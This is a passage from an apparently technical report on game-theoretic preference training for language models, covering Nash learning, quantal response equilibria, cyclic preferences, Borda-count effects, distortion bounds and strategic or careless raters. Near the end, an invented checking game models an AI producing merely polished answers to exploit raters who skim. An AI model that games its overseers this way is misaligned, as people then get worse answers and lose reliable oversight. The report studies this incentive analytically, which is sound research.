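The solution of the regularized game is a logit QRE of a different game, in which a player who gives answer $y$ receives that answer's win rate plus a bonus of $\tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The same bonus turned the KL penalty into an entropy term for a single policy.

In the original game, where the payoffs are win rates alone, the solution may not be an ordinary QRE because it can violate monotonicity, Goeree and colleagues' requirement that a player choose better options more often than worse ones. In the running example at $\tau = 1$, the equilibrium policy gives C, the most common answer under the reference, 43% of the time and A only 26%, although A beats that policy in 74% of comparisons and C beats it in 33%. A person who played this way would look both noisy and biased toward C.

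Papers differ on whether to call the solution a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study two-player zero-sum games in which a penalty pulls each player toward a fixed policy, called a magnet. They use "QRE" when the magnet is uniform and "regularized equilibrium" for the general case. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive the fixed point for language models with an arbitrary reference policy and call it a QRE. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, also call the solution "a unique quantal response equilibrium" without qualification. Two other 2026 papers use more careful terms. Lee, Hong and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use regularized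 Nash equilibrium and credit McKelvey and Palfrey with the underlying idea. Vojnović, in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, uses "regularised Nash policy".

Sokota and colleagues' usage seems better because the bonus depends on $\tau$. Changing the penalty weight therefore changes the game's payoffs as well as the players' precision, whereas in an ordinary QRE the payoffs stay fixed as the precision varies.

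### The running example as a game

The table gives the equilibrium at $\tau = 0.25$ for the usual raters, who have precision $\lambda = 1$, and for raters who never make an error. Each win rate is against the equilibrium policy.

| Answer | Reference | Win rate, $\lambda = 1$ | Equilibrium, $\lambda = 1$ | Win rate, no errors | Equilibrium, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 66% | 0.47 | 67% | 0.66 |
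| B | 0.30 | 45% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.18 |
| C | 0.50 | 25% | 0.23 | 8% | 0.16 |

One can check an entry by hand. At $\lambda = 1$, A leads B by 21 percentage points, so A's odds against B are $\frac{0.2}{0.3}\,e^{0.21/0.25}$, or about 1.56 to 1, which matches 0.47 to 0.30.

With error-free raters, the reward gaps diverge, so the optimal policy under the standard objective would always give A. The game's solution gives A only 66% of the time. Win rates cannot exceed 1, so the exponent $P(y \succ \pi)/\tau$ cannot exceed $1/\tau$, which is 4 here, however large the reward gaps are. Vojnović makes the same point with a reward gap of 6, where the better answer already wins 99.8% of comparisons and a larger gap could add almost nothing to its win rate.

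Ties hold A back further, because the more often the policy gives A, the more often A is compared with itself. A would win 90% of the time against the reference policy, but it wins 67% against the equilibrium policy. With only two answers, if raters prefer one to the other with probability $p$, the preferred answer's lead in win rate is always $p - 1/2$. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the equilibrium policy gives the preferred answer with probability $\sigma((p - 1/2)/\tau)$, which is 88% when raters are unanimous and $\tau = 0.25$. The IPO formula gives the same probability in this case, because the lead doesn't depend on the opponent.

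The ceiling also changes the effect of a given $\tau$. When utilities are close, the logistic curve has a slope of about 1/4, so a utility gap of 0.1 changes the win rate by only about 0.025. For small gaps, the game at weight $\tau$ therefore behaves like the standard objective at $4\tau$. Even with the larger gaps in the example, the equilibrium at $\tau = 0.25$ resembles the earlier policy at $\tau = 1$, which was (0.53, 0.29, 0.18). To give A 99% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, the standard objective needs $\tau = 0.2$ and the game needs about 0.046. After trying several values, Munos and colleagues also used a smaller $\tau$ for the game (0.008) than for the reward-based baseline (0.05).

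As with IPO, rater precision and the penalty weight no longer cancel. Doubling both, to $\lambda = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, lowers A's share from 47% to 38%.

A rival can beat the equilibrium policy if the penalties are ignored. At $\lambda = 1$, a rival that always gave A would win 66% of comparisons with it. But the rival's penalty would be 0.40 against the policy's 0.06, so its total score would be 0.31, below the 0.50 it would get by matching the policy. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes the same property in training for games of hidden information, where a fixed uniform magnet leads to a QRE and leaves the players exploitable however long training lasts. For a language model, this is the intended result if the developer trusts the reference, but it reduces quality if the win rates were right.

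### Computing it with Nash-MD

Solving the fixed-point equation for three answers takes a few lines of code, but a language model has too many possible answers to list. The obvious method is self-play, in which the policy repeatedly improves against its current version. But in zero-sum games, the policies can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Their average often converges, but averaging would mean storing and running many large models.

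Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent, a standard optimization method), has the policy play against a version of itself that is closer to the reference. With step size $\eta$, each round computes

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

The first formula pulls the policy back toward the reference, and the second raises the answers that do well against the result. The authors prove that each round satisfies

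$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau^*, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2,$$

where $\pi_\tau^*$ is the equilibrium. Each round thus removes a share $\eta\tau$ of the remaining distance and may add an error of up to $2\eta^2$. A large step makes faster progress but leaves a larger error, so the step size has to shrink over time. With $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the divergence after $T$ rounds is at most $\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$, and this holds for the latest policy, with no averaging.

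In the first round of the running example, the policy plays against the reference and reaches (0.456, 0.319, 0.225), which is only 0.0008 nats from the equilibrium. The theorem's bound at that point is 32 nats. At $\tau = 0.008$ the bound stays above 1 nat for the first 125,000 rounds, so it guarantees little about a real training run. Zhou and colleagues' method looks one step ahead before each update and shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor per round. If the estimated win rates are noisy, the policy ends up near the equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the amount of noise.

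For actual language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a gradient step. They trained summarizers this way and used PaLM 2, a large Google model, to judge the results. The best version beat a reward-trained baseline in 60% of comparisons, while plain self-play won 49% against it. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to the baseline in 85% of comparisons, which is a good reason to train against an opponent that changes during training. Munos and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than RLHF, because the two pipelines used different models of the raters and they did little tuning.

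### Preferences that go in circles

The strongest argument for the game is that some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward. The rater described earlier prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A reward that agreed with these majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. If all pairs come up equally often, Bradley-Terry assigns A, B and C equal scores, so the trained policy equals the reference policy for every $\tau$.

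The game has an equilibrium despite the cycle. With no penalty, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors, because any policy that favored one answer would lose to the answer that beats it. As *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes, an equilibrium has to be mixed whenever no answer wins a majority against all the others, even at $\tau = 0$. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, have called the equilibrium without a penalty a "maximal lottery" since the 1960s. At $\tau = 0.25$ with the usual reference, the equilibrium is about (0.19, 0.37, 0.44). B's share is higher than in the reference because B beats C, the most common answer.

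A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's ranking is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people who rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a preference model trained on their pooled choices will show a cycle, with each preference at 67%.

A reward model trained on cyclic preferences also depends on which answers the raters see, and Munos and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the preferences. Suppose the compared answers in the 70% cycle come from the reference policy, so that C appears often and A seldom. The best-fitting rewards are then about −0.08 for A, 0.32 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward because it is usually compared with C, which it tends to beat. An ideal preference model would return 70% for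 each pair however often the answers appeared, but one trained on limited data would be least accurate on rare pairs.

Another of their examples seems weaker because it compares the game with reward maximization that has no KL penalty. Three groups of nearly equal size each have one strong preference, and these preferences form a cycle. A small majority makes the reward for one answer slightly higher, so a policy that maximizes reward always gives that answer, while the game's equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time. If one group has 30.3% of the people and the others 34.8% each, the reward gaps are at most 0.06. With a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 0.25$, the standard KL-regularized objective would then give the answers 37%, 33% and 29% of the time, so the penalty alone prevents the collapse to one answer.

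A model can represent cycles without storing a separate number for every pair of answers. Lee and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features and compute the log-odds that one answer beats another from a product of their two lists. Swapping the answers changes the product's sign. In the simplest cyclic version, answers lie on a circle rather than on a line as in Bradley-Terry, and each answer beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle reproduce the 70% cycle exactly.

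### Risk-sensitive preference games

The payoff in all these games is an average, so it doesn't show where an answer fails. Suppose one answer beats each of the opponent's answers 60% of the time, while another always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest. Both have a win rate of 60%, so the equilibrium formula doesn't distinguish between them.

Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure of risk. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, had developed the same idea for games in general. One of their measures, entropic risk, gives answer $y$ the score

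$$-\frac{1}{k} \log \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,e^{-k P(y \succ y')}.$$

As $k$ goes to zero, this becomes the ordinary win rate, and as $k$ grows, it approaches the answer's win rate in its worst match-up. At $k = 2$ the steady answer keeps its score of 0.60, while the erratic one drops to 0.37. Horwitz and colleagues can also apply such a measure across groups of raters, so an answer that 60% of groups love and 40% hate scores below one that every group likes moderately.

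In the original game, training can use a single policy as both players because their win rates add up to 1. Risk scores don't have this property, but with the risk measures in question, adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the score. Horwitz and colleagues use this to show that the two players' scores for an answer differ only by a constant, which cancels in the exponential formula. Self-play therefore still works, and the equilibrium equation keeps its form, with the risk score in place of $P(y \succ \pi)$. They call its solution a risk-sensitive QRE. They guarantee fast convergence to it only when $\tau$ is large enough relative to the distortion that the risk measure introduces.

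How much the equilibrium moves depends on the preferences. In the running example with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, scoring every answer by its worst match-up barely changes the equilibrium, which becomes (0.47, 0.28, 0.25), because A does better than B, and B better than C, against every opponent. In the language-model experiments, Horwitz and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in win rate and consistent gains in safety. Risk scores are harder to estimate because a small sample of opponents gives a biased score, and more training doesn't remove the bias. In a simulated game with 15 samples per step, a correction that tracks the bias during training cut the squared error from about $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

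### What the formula leaves out

QRE began as a theory of how separate people behave toward one another. In the preference game, both players are copies of one model, and Lee and colleagues point out that the learner controls both. Only one copy answers users, and it doesn't compete with anyone when it does. The opponent is there to define what a good answer is. QRE assumes that players correctly judge how noisy the others are. Players in an experiment might not, but the assumption is trivially true in the preference game because the equation uses the policy's own probabilities as the opponent's.

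The raters, who are the only people involved, are not players at all. They appear inside the payoff matrix $P$, and their mistakes change the payoffs without entering the response formula. The game therefore contains two kinds of noise with separate parameters, $\lambda$ for the raters and $1/\tau$ for the policies, and the QRE describes only the policies. It implies nothing about whether raters choose by the logit rule, because the derivation works for any matrix in which $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ add up to 1. (If raters chose their labels with an eye to what the model would learn, they would become players, and the game would be a different one.)

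Finally, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated precision by fitting the model to data from a variety of experiments by maximum likelihood, so $\lambda$ summarized how people had played. Munos and colleagues picked $\tau = 0.008$ from four candidate values rather than inferring it from anyone's choices. This value corresponds to a precision of 125. At that precision, if the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, a 51-to-49 preference between them becomes a 78-to-22 split in the trained policy. An experiment can show that a QRE with a fitted $\lambda$ predicts people badly, but a policy that departs from the formula at $\tau = 0.008$ only shows that training hasn't converged.

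## What happens when the raters disagree with one another?

The preference game uses win rates directly, whether they come from one noisy rater or from many people who want different things. Reward-based training instead assumes that a single set of utilities explains all the labels. If raters' utilities differ, this assumption fails even when each rater follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

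Suppose all raters have precision 3. Three quarters of them give A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the other quarter give them utilities of 0, 1 and 2. A majority rater prefers A to B 95% of the time, and a minority rater does so 5% of the time. In the pooled data, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time.

These are the same three rates as in the earlier example, where everyone agreed that A was best but half of the raters clicked at random. No single set of scores fits them, as that example showed, so a mixture of logistic choosers is not logistic. The rates match because a minority rater and a majority rater together choose each answer half of the time, just as two random clickers would. If each person labels only one pair, we cannot tell from the data whether the raters are careful but disagree, or agree but half of them are careless. We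 could tell by asking each rater to compare A and B twice, since the careful raters would make the same choice both times in 91% of cases, and the group with random clickers in only 70%.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three pairs with equal weight puts the scores of neighboring answers 0.71 apart. Raters who all had the majority's utilities and a precision of 0.71 would produce roughly the same fit, though every rater's precision is really 3. As a result, with the usual reference policy and $\tau = 1$, the trained policy gives A 43% of the time, compared with 93% if all raters shared the majority's tastes.

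A continuous spread of tastes has the same effect. If the gap $\lambda(u - u')$ is normally distributed across raters with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the pooled choice rate is 65%, whereas it would be 73% if every rater had a gap of 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Shirali and colleagues that training on pooled labels differs from using the average of individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences vary.

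### Ranking by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters disagree, a single Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, provided all pairs come up equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the others.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let $\mu(y')$ be the probability that $y'$ comes up as the opponent. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

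$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

The right side is the Borda count of $y$, and the left side is the model's predicted average win rate for $y$. The fitted model therefore matches every answer's average win rate, but not necessarily the win rate for each pair. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The KL-regularized policy therefore gives answers with higher Borda counts a higher probability relative to the reference.

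Ranking answers by their average win rate can produce a different order from both the majority's preference and average utility. Suppose 55% of raters rank a blunt answer first, a tactful one second and an evasive one last, while the other 45% rank the tactful answer first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last. No rater makes errors. The blunt answer beats each of the others 55% of the time. The tactful answer beats the blunt one 45% of the time and the evasive one always, an average of 72.5%, so it gets the highest reward although a majority prefers the blunt answer. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. Critics of the Borda count, which ranks options in the same way, object that it favors bland ones.

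Whether the tactful answer is better on average depends on utilities that the comparisons don't record. If the 55% value the blunt answer at 1 and the tactful one at 0.9, while the 45% value them at 0 and 1, the tactful answer has the higher average utility, 0.945 against 0.55. If everyone instead values the tactful answer at only 0.1, its average is lower, 0.1 against 0.55. Both cases produce the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot identify the order of average utilities. They also show that the reward order is right if people's departures from the average utility are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each.

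Siththaranjan and colleagues also found effects of pooling in real labels. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the answer pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the labels has no information about which criterion applied to each. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where the two criteria conflict. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the rate for the combined labels from 25% to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

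The Borda result depends on which pairs are compared. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons between possible outcomes to train a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube. Most of the candidate outcomes came from the model's own predictions, so some appeared far more often than others. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

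### How much utility can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by what they call distortion. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average utility that users get from policy $\pi$. Each user has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and follows Bradley-Terry with a precision $\lambda$ that everyone shares. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case value of

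$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} W(\pi')}{W(\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the method produces from unlimited comparisons, and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies within the same KL bound. The worst case covers every possible population, reference policy and bound. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the achievable average utility.

If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the utility gap, pooled win rates would depend only on average utilities, and comparisons would be enough to find the best answer. The logistic curve bends, so Gölz and colleagues bound it by two straight lines. Between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, its height above 1/2 is never more than the tangent at zero, which has slope $a = \lambda/4$. It is also never less than the chord joining the two ends, which has slope $b = \sigma(\lambda) - 1/2$. It follows that

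$$\sigma\big(\lambda(u - u')\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le a\,u - b\,u'.$$

If $u \ge u'$, the tangent gives an upper bound of $a(u - u')$, which is at most $au - bu'$ because $b$ is smaller than $a$. If $u < u'$, the curve is the mirror image, so the chord gives an upper bound of $b(u - u')$, which is also at most $au - bu'$. Because $au - bu'$ is linear, one can average over users and replace each utility with its mean.

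Now take the equilibrium of the preference game, with both players restricted to the KL bound. The equilibrium policy $\pi$ wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted rival, including the policy $\pi'$ with the highest average utility. Therefore $0 \le a\,W(\pi) - b\,W(\pi')$, and

$$\frac{W(\pi')}{W(\pi)} \le \frac{a}{b} = \frac{\lambda}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}.$$

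This is 1.08 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2.53 at $\lambda = 5$, and it approaches $\lambda/2$ as $\lambda$ grows. The argument holds for any reference policy, any KL bound and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of being chosen. With a penalty instead of a bound, the guarantee compares the policy only with others that are no further from the reference. This guarantee is weak at a large $\tau$, since all such policies are nearly the same.

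No method can guarantee less distortion if each user labels one pair. At $\lambda = 5$, suppose that 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference then offsets the majority's faint one, so both answers in any pair are equally likely to be chosen. The developer cannot tell from the labels which answer is special, and with thousands of answers a guess will almost certainly miss it. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0247 and the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. If users label several pairs, their patterns of choice might reveal the special answer, but the bound still applies to Nash learning and reward-based training.

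### Why careful raters make the worst case worse

The unavoidable loss grows as raters make fewer errors because errors carry information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. High-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, while low-income students badly need to hear about it. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 in utility if the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 1. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.12.

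| Precision $\lambda$ | Chance of choosing a worthless answer over a perfect one | Comparisons won by mentioning the grant | Unavoidable distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 53% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 50.1% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 42% | 5.00 |
| No errors | 0% | 20% | Unbounded |

High-income users are nearly indifferent, so at $\lambda = 1$ they choose almost at random, while low-income users favor the mention 73% of the time. The stronger preference has more influence on the pooled rate, so mentioning the grant wins. When nobody makes errors, a loss of 0.1 determines a choice as reliably as a gain of 1, so the majority wins by 80 to 20.

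Noisy raters are still not preferable in practice, because the bounds assume unlimited data. At $\lambda = 0.1$, mentioning the grant would win 50.3% of comparisons, and the developer would need about 100,000 labels to distinguish that from an even split. Careful raters also do no such harm where people agree. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider a group in which nearly all members share a favorite answer that the KL bound permits. They prove that if no other permitted policy can beat a policy within the group, that policy gives the group nearly the best possible average utility.

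### Where reward-based training can lose more

Without a KL bound, reward-based training selects the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion at $\lambda = 5$ is between 3.5 and 6.4, compared with 2.5 for Nash learning. With a KL bound, this distortion can grow exponentially in $\lambda$.

An example adapted from their proof shows how. At $\lambda = 5$, 97% of users value answer X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1. The other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The reference policy gives X and Y half the time each and almost never gives Z, so the KL bound leaves only X and Y to choose between. X is much better, with an average utility of 0.194 against 0.03, and users prefer it to Y 71% of the time.

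But suppose that 99% of the answers in the comparison data are copies of Z. The rewards of X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. X beats Z 3.2% of the time, and Y beats it 3.6% of the time because a small group loves Y. Y therefore gets the higher reward, and a policy that switches to Y delivers less than a sixth of the achievable utility. Nash learning avoids this because the opponent must also stay near the reference, which almost never gives Z. The outcome therefore depends on the direct comparison between X and Y.

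The loss has no upper bound, even at a fixed $\lambda$, if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently. An answer may then earn a high reward because it was compared mostly with weak answers. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry to users' votes between language models, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

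*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), a later paper with one author in common, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. It studies reward-based training with clipped rewards, meaning scores beyond a set limit count as that limit. In a representative range of penalty weights, the distortion grows roughly as $\lambda B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions are the same, reward-based training comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. In the example above, Z makes up 99% of the data but almost none of the reference policy's answers, so $B$ is very large. Most comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from the model that preference training started from, which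 should keep the mismatch much smaller. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers has less protection against this mismatch.

### Worst cases and working chatbots

These bounds describe the worst-case population, and typical data may be far from it. Gölz and colleagues consider the guarantee for Nash learning reasonable. If a user picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, $\lambda$ is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34.

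Distortion also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. In the example with the special answer, the ratio of 2.53 comes from a difference of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility for every answer would change nobody's choices, but the ratio would fall to 1.03. The precision $\lambda$ is also defined on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. The running example has utilities from 0 to 2 and $\lambda = 1$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 2$ on this scale and a bound of 1.31.

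Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings as utilities. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, and a method that can give different groups different answers reduced this to 1.08. Rating four coffees is much simpler than rating open-ended text, where a reward model must also generalize across prompts. The theory of distortion treats one prompt at a time, so it doesn't account for this generalization.

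Social choice theorists have a different complaint, about majorities rather than average utility. They often require a voting rule to be Condorcet consistent, which means that an option must come first if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Reward-based training fails this test in the example with the blunt answer. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute the method's success in practice to the fact that most pairs get only one label, so the observed win rate for a pair is 0 or 1. An answer that wins all its labeled pairs then gets the highest reward. If there are several labels per pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing them with the majority's verdict before training. Training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems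 already use majority labels.

The argument about single labels is weaker than it sounds, because the answer that wins among the collected labels may not be the majority's favorite. If a different random rater labels each of the three pairs in the example, the blunt answer wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, compared with 45% for the tactful answer. A reward model that generalizes across many similar prompts may also average such labels, which would restore the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues explain the practical success more simply, noting that it has come on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

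Majority labels satisfy the Condorcet requirement, but they discard the win rates, which carry information about how much people care. In the example, majority labels rank the blunt answer first whether the tactful one is worth 0.945 or 0.1 on average.

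## What changes if the rater is a player in the game?

So far, the raters' choice rates have been fixed, so they preferred A to B 73% of the time however much training changed the policy. But the rates can change if raters care what the model will learn from their labels, or if their effort depends on the answers they expect to see. Raters are then players in the full sense, because their best choice and the best policy depend on each other.

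### Votes meant to steer the model

The Borda count gives some raters a reason to lie. In the earlier example with the blunt, tactful and evasive answers, 55% of raters like the blunt one best, but the tactful one gets the highest reward because its average win rate is 72.5%, compared with 55% for the blunt one. The raters who favor the blunt answer can change this by pretending to prefer the evasive answer, which they actually rank last, to the tactful one. The tactful answer's average then drops to 45%, the evasive answer's rises to 50%, and the blunt answer comes first with 55%. This works even if only 36% of all raters lie.

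Siththaranjan and colleagues noted this incentive alongside their Borda result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting labels is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to work even when people try to manipulate them.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies $k$ labelers who each follow the Bradley-Terry model but may label according to a false reward function. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by doing this, whatever the others do. Two existing methods for diverse labelers are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeler can in the worst case make the policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

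Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labelers no reason to misreport their preferences, can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the achievable average utility, where $k$ is the number of labelers. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule may please only one of the $k$ labelers, and the second may exclude every answer that anyone likes.

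They therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each labeler's reward separately, as a set of weights on features of the answer, and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose three labelers put weights of 1, 1 and −1 on formality. The mean is positive, so a policy trained on it becomes formal. If the third labels as though the weight were −5, the mean turns negative and the policy becomes informal, but the median stays at 1. Under further assumptions, including that the policy can adjust each feature independently, the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeler provides more data, and if the number of labelers grows too, the policy approaches the best one. But if the third labeler's weight really is −5, an informal policy has the higher average utility, and the median still produces a formal one.

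Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older peer-prediction schemes, which can reward truthful opinions even when nobody can immediately observe a correct answer. But Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Not every rater has a reason to steer the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who supply independent evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority over the outcome as representatives of the public. The representatives are probably the most tempted to vote strategically. A contractor who applies the company's guidelines, and whose labels are pooled with thousands of others, has little to gain from lying but may well want to finish sooner.

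### Labels that cost effort

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suppose that a rater judges some share of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The rater chooses that share by weighing pay against effort, and the company cannot observe it.

The usual remedy is to have an expert inspect a sample of the labels. This works poorly when many comparisons are close, because careful and careless raters produce similar labels. On three of four public datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected labels per rater. The paper proposes giving raters some of the same comparisons twice. If a careful judgment comes out the same way 95% of the time, a rater who is always careful agrees with their own earlier labels 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 86% of the time. The company can then tie pay to this self-agreement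 rate. With $n$ repeated comparisons, pay that rises linearly with the rate comes within about $1/n$ of the ideal result, in which the company observes care directly, while an all-or-nothing bonus comes within only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring a logarithm.

But this test catches only careless raters who choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would agree with themselves every time while hardly reading. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyzes pay based on how raters answer questions with known answers. Such questions could catch this shortcut if the longer answer is sometimes wrong.

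Raters may also put less effort into some comparisons than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from rational inattention, in which precision is the inverse of the cost of information, and lets precision vary between pairs. A choice rate near 50% could then mean either that the answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that takes work to see. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small reward gap.

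Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Take answers A, B and C with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and suppose C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. In a version of Xing's example, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so by the Borda result B gets the higher reward. More labels would not help, because the rates themselves are misleading.

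Raters' effort, and the errors that result, also depend on how often they expect to find something wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The rarer the cancerous cells, the larger the share of them that students missed. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of those. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, since voting amplifies an error that most people make. In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, workers missed fewer cancerous cells when these made up 50% rather than 20% of the images on which they received feedback, even though the share among the unlabeled images stayed at 20%.

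The effect may not carry over from blood cells to text. If it does, a policy that gives fewer bad answers also makes raters more likely to miss each one that remains.

### A checking game

The following game is this report's illustration, with invented payoffs. A model gives either a sound answer or a merely polished one, and a rater either checks the answer or skims it. The model earns 0.6 for a sound answer. A polished answer earns it 1 if the rater skims and 0 if the rater checks. The rater loses 0.25 by checking and 1 by skimming a polished answer. The reference policy gives polished answers 10% of the time, and $\tau = 0.1$.

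Let $q$ be the share of polished answers and $c$ the share of answers that the rater checks. A polished answer earns $1 - c$ on average, so the KL-regularized policy has odds of

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{(1 - c - 0.6)/0.1}.$$

Checking costs 0.25 and skimming costs $q$ on average, so a rater who responds by the logit rule with precision $\lambda$ checks with probability

$$c = \sigma\big(\lambda(q - 0.25)\big).$$

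The rater checks more when polished answers are more common, and the model gives fewer polished answers when the rater checks more, so the two equations have exactly one solution. The table lists this solution and the rater's average loss for different raters. The right half repeats the calculation for a model that earns only 0.2 for a sound answer.

| Rater | Polished (sound pays 0.6) | Checked | Loss | Polished (sound pays 0.2) | Checked | Loss |
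|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 4% | 50% | 0.14 | 69% | 50% | 0.47 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 14% | 36% | 0.18 | 36% | 64% | 0.29 |
| No errors | 25% | 29% | 0.25 | 25% | 69% | 0.25 |

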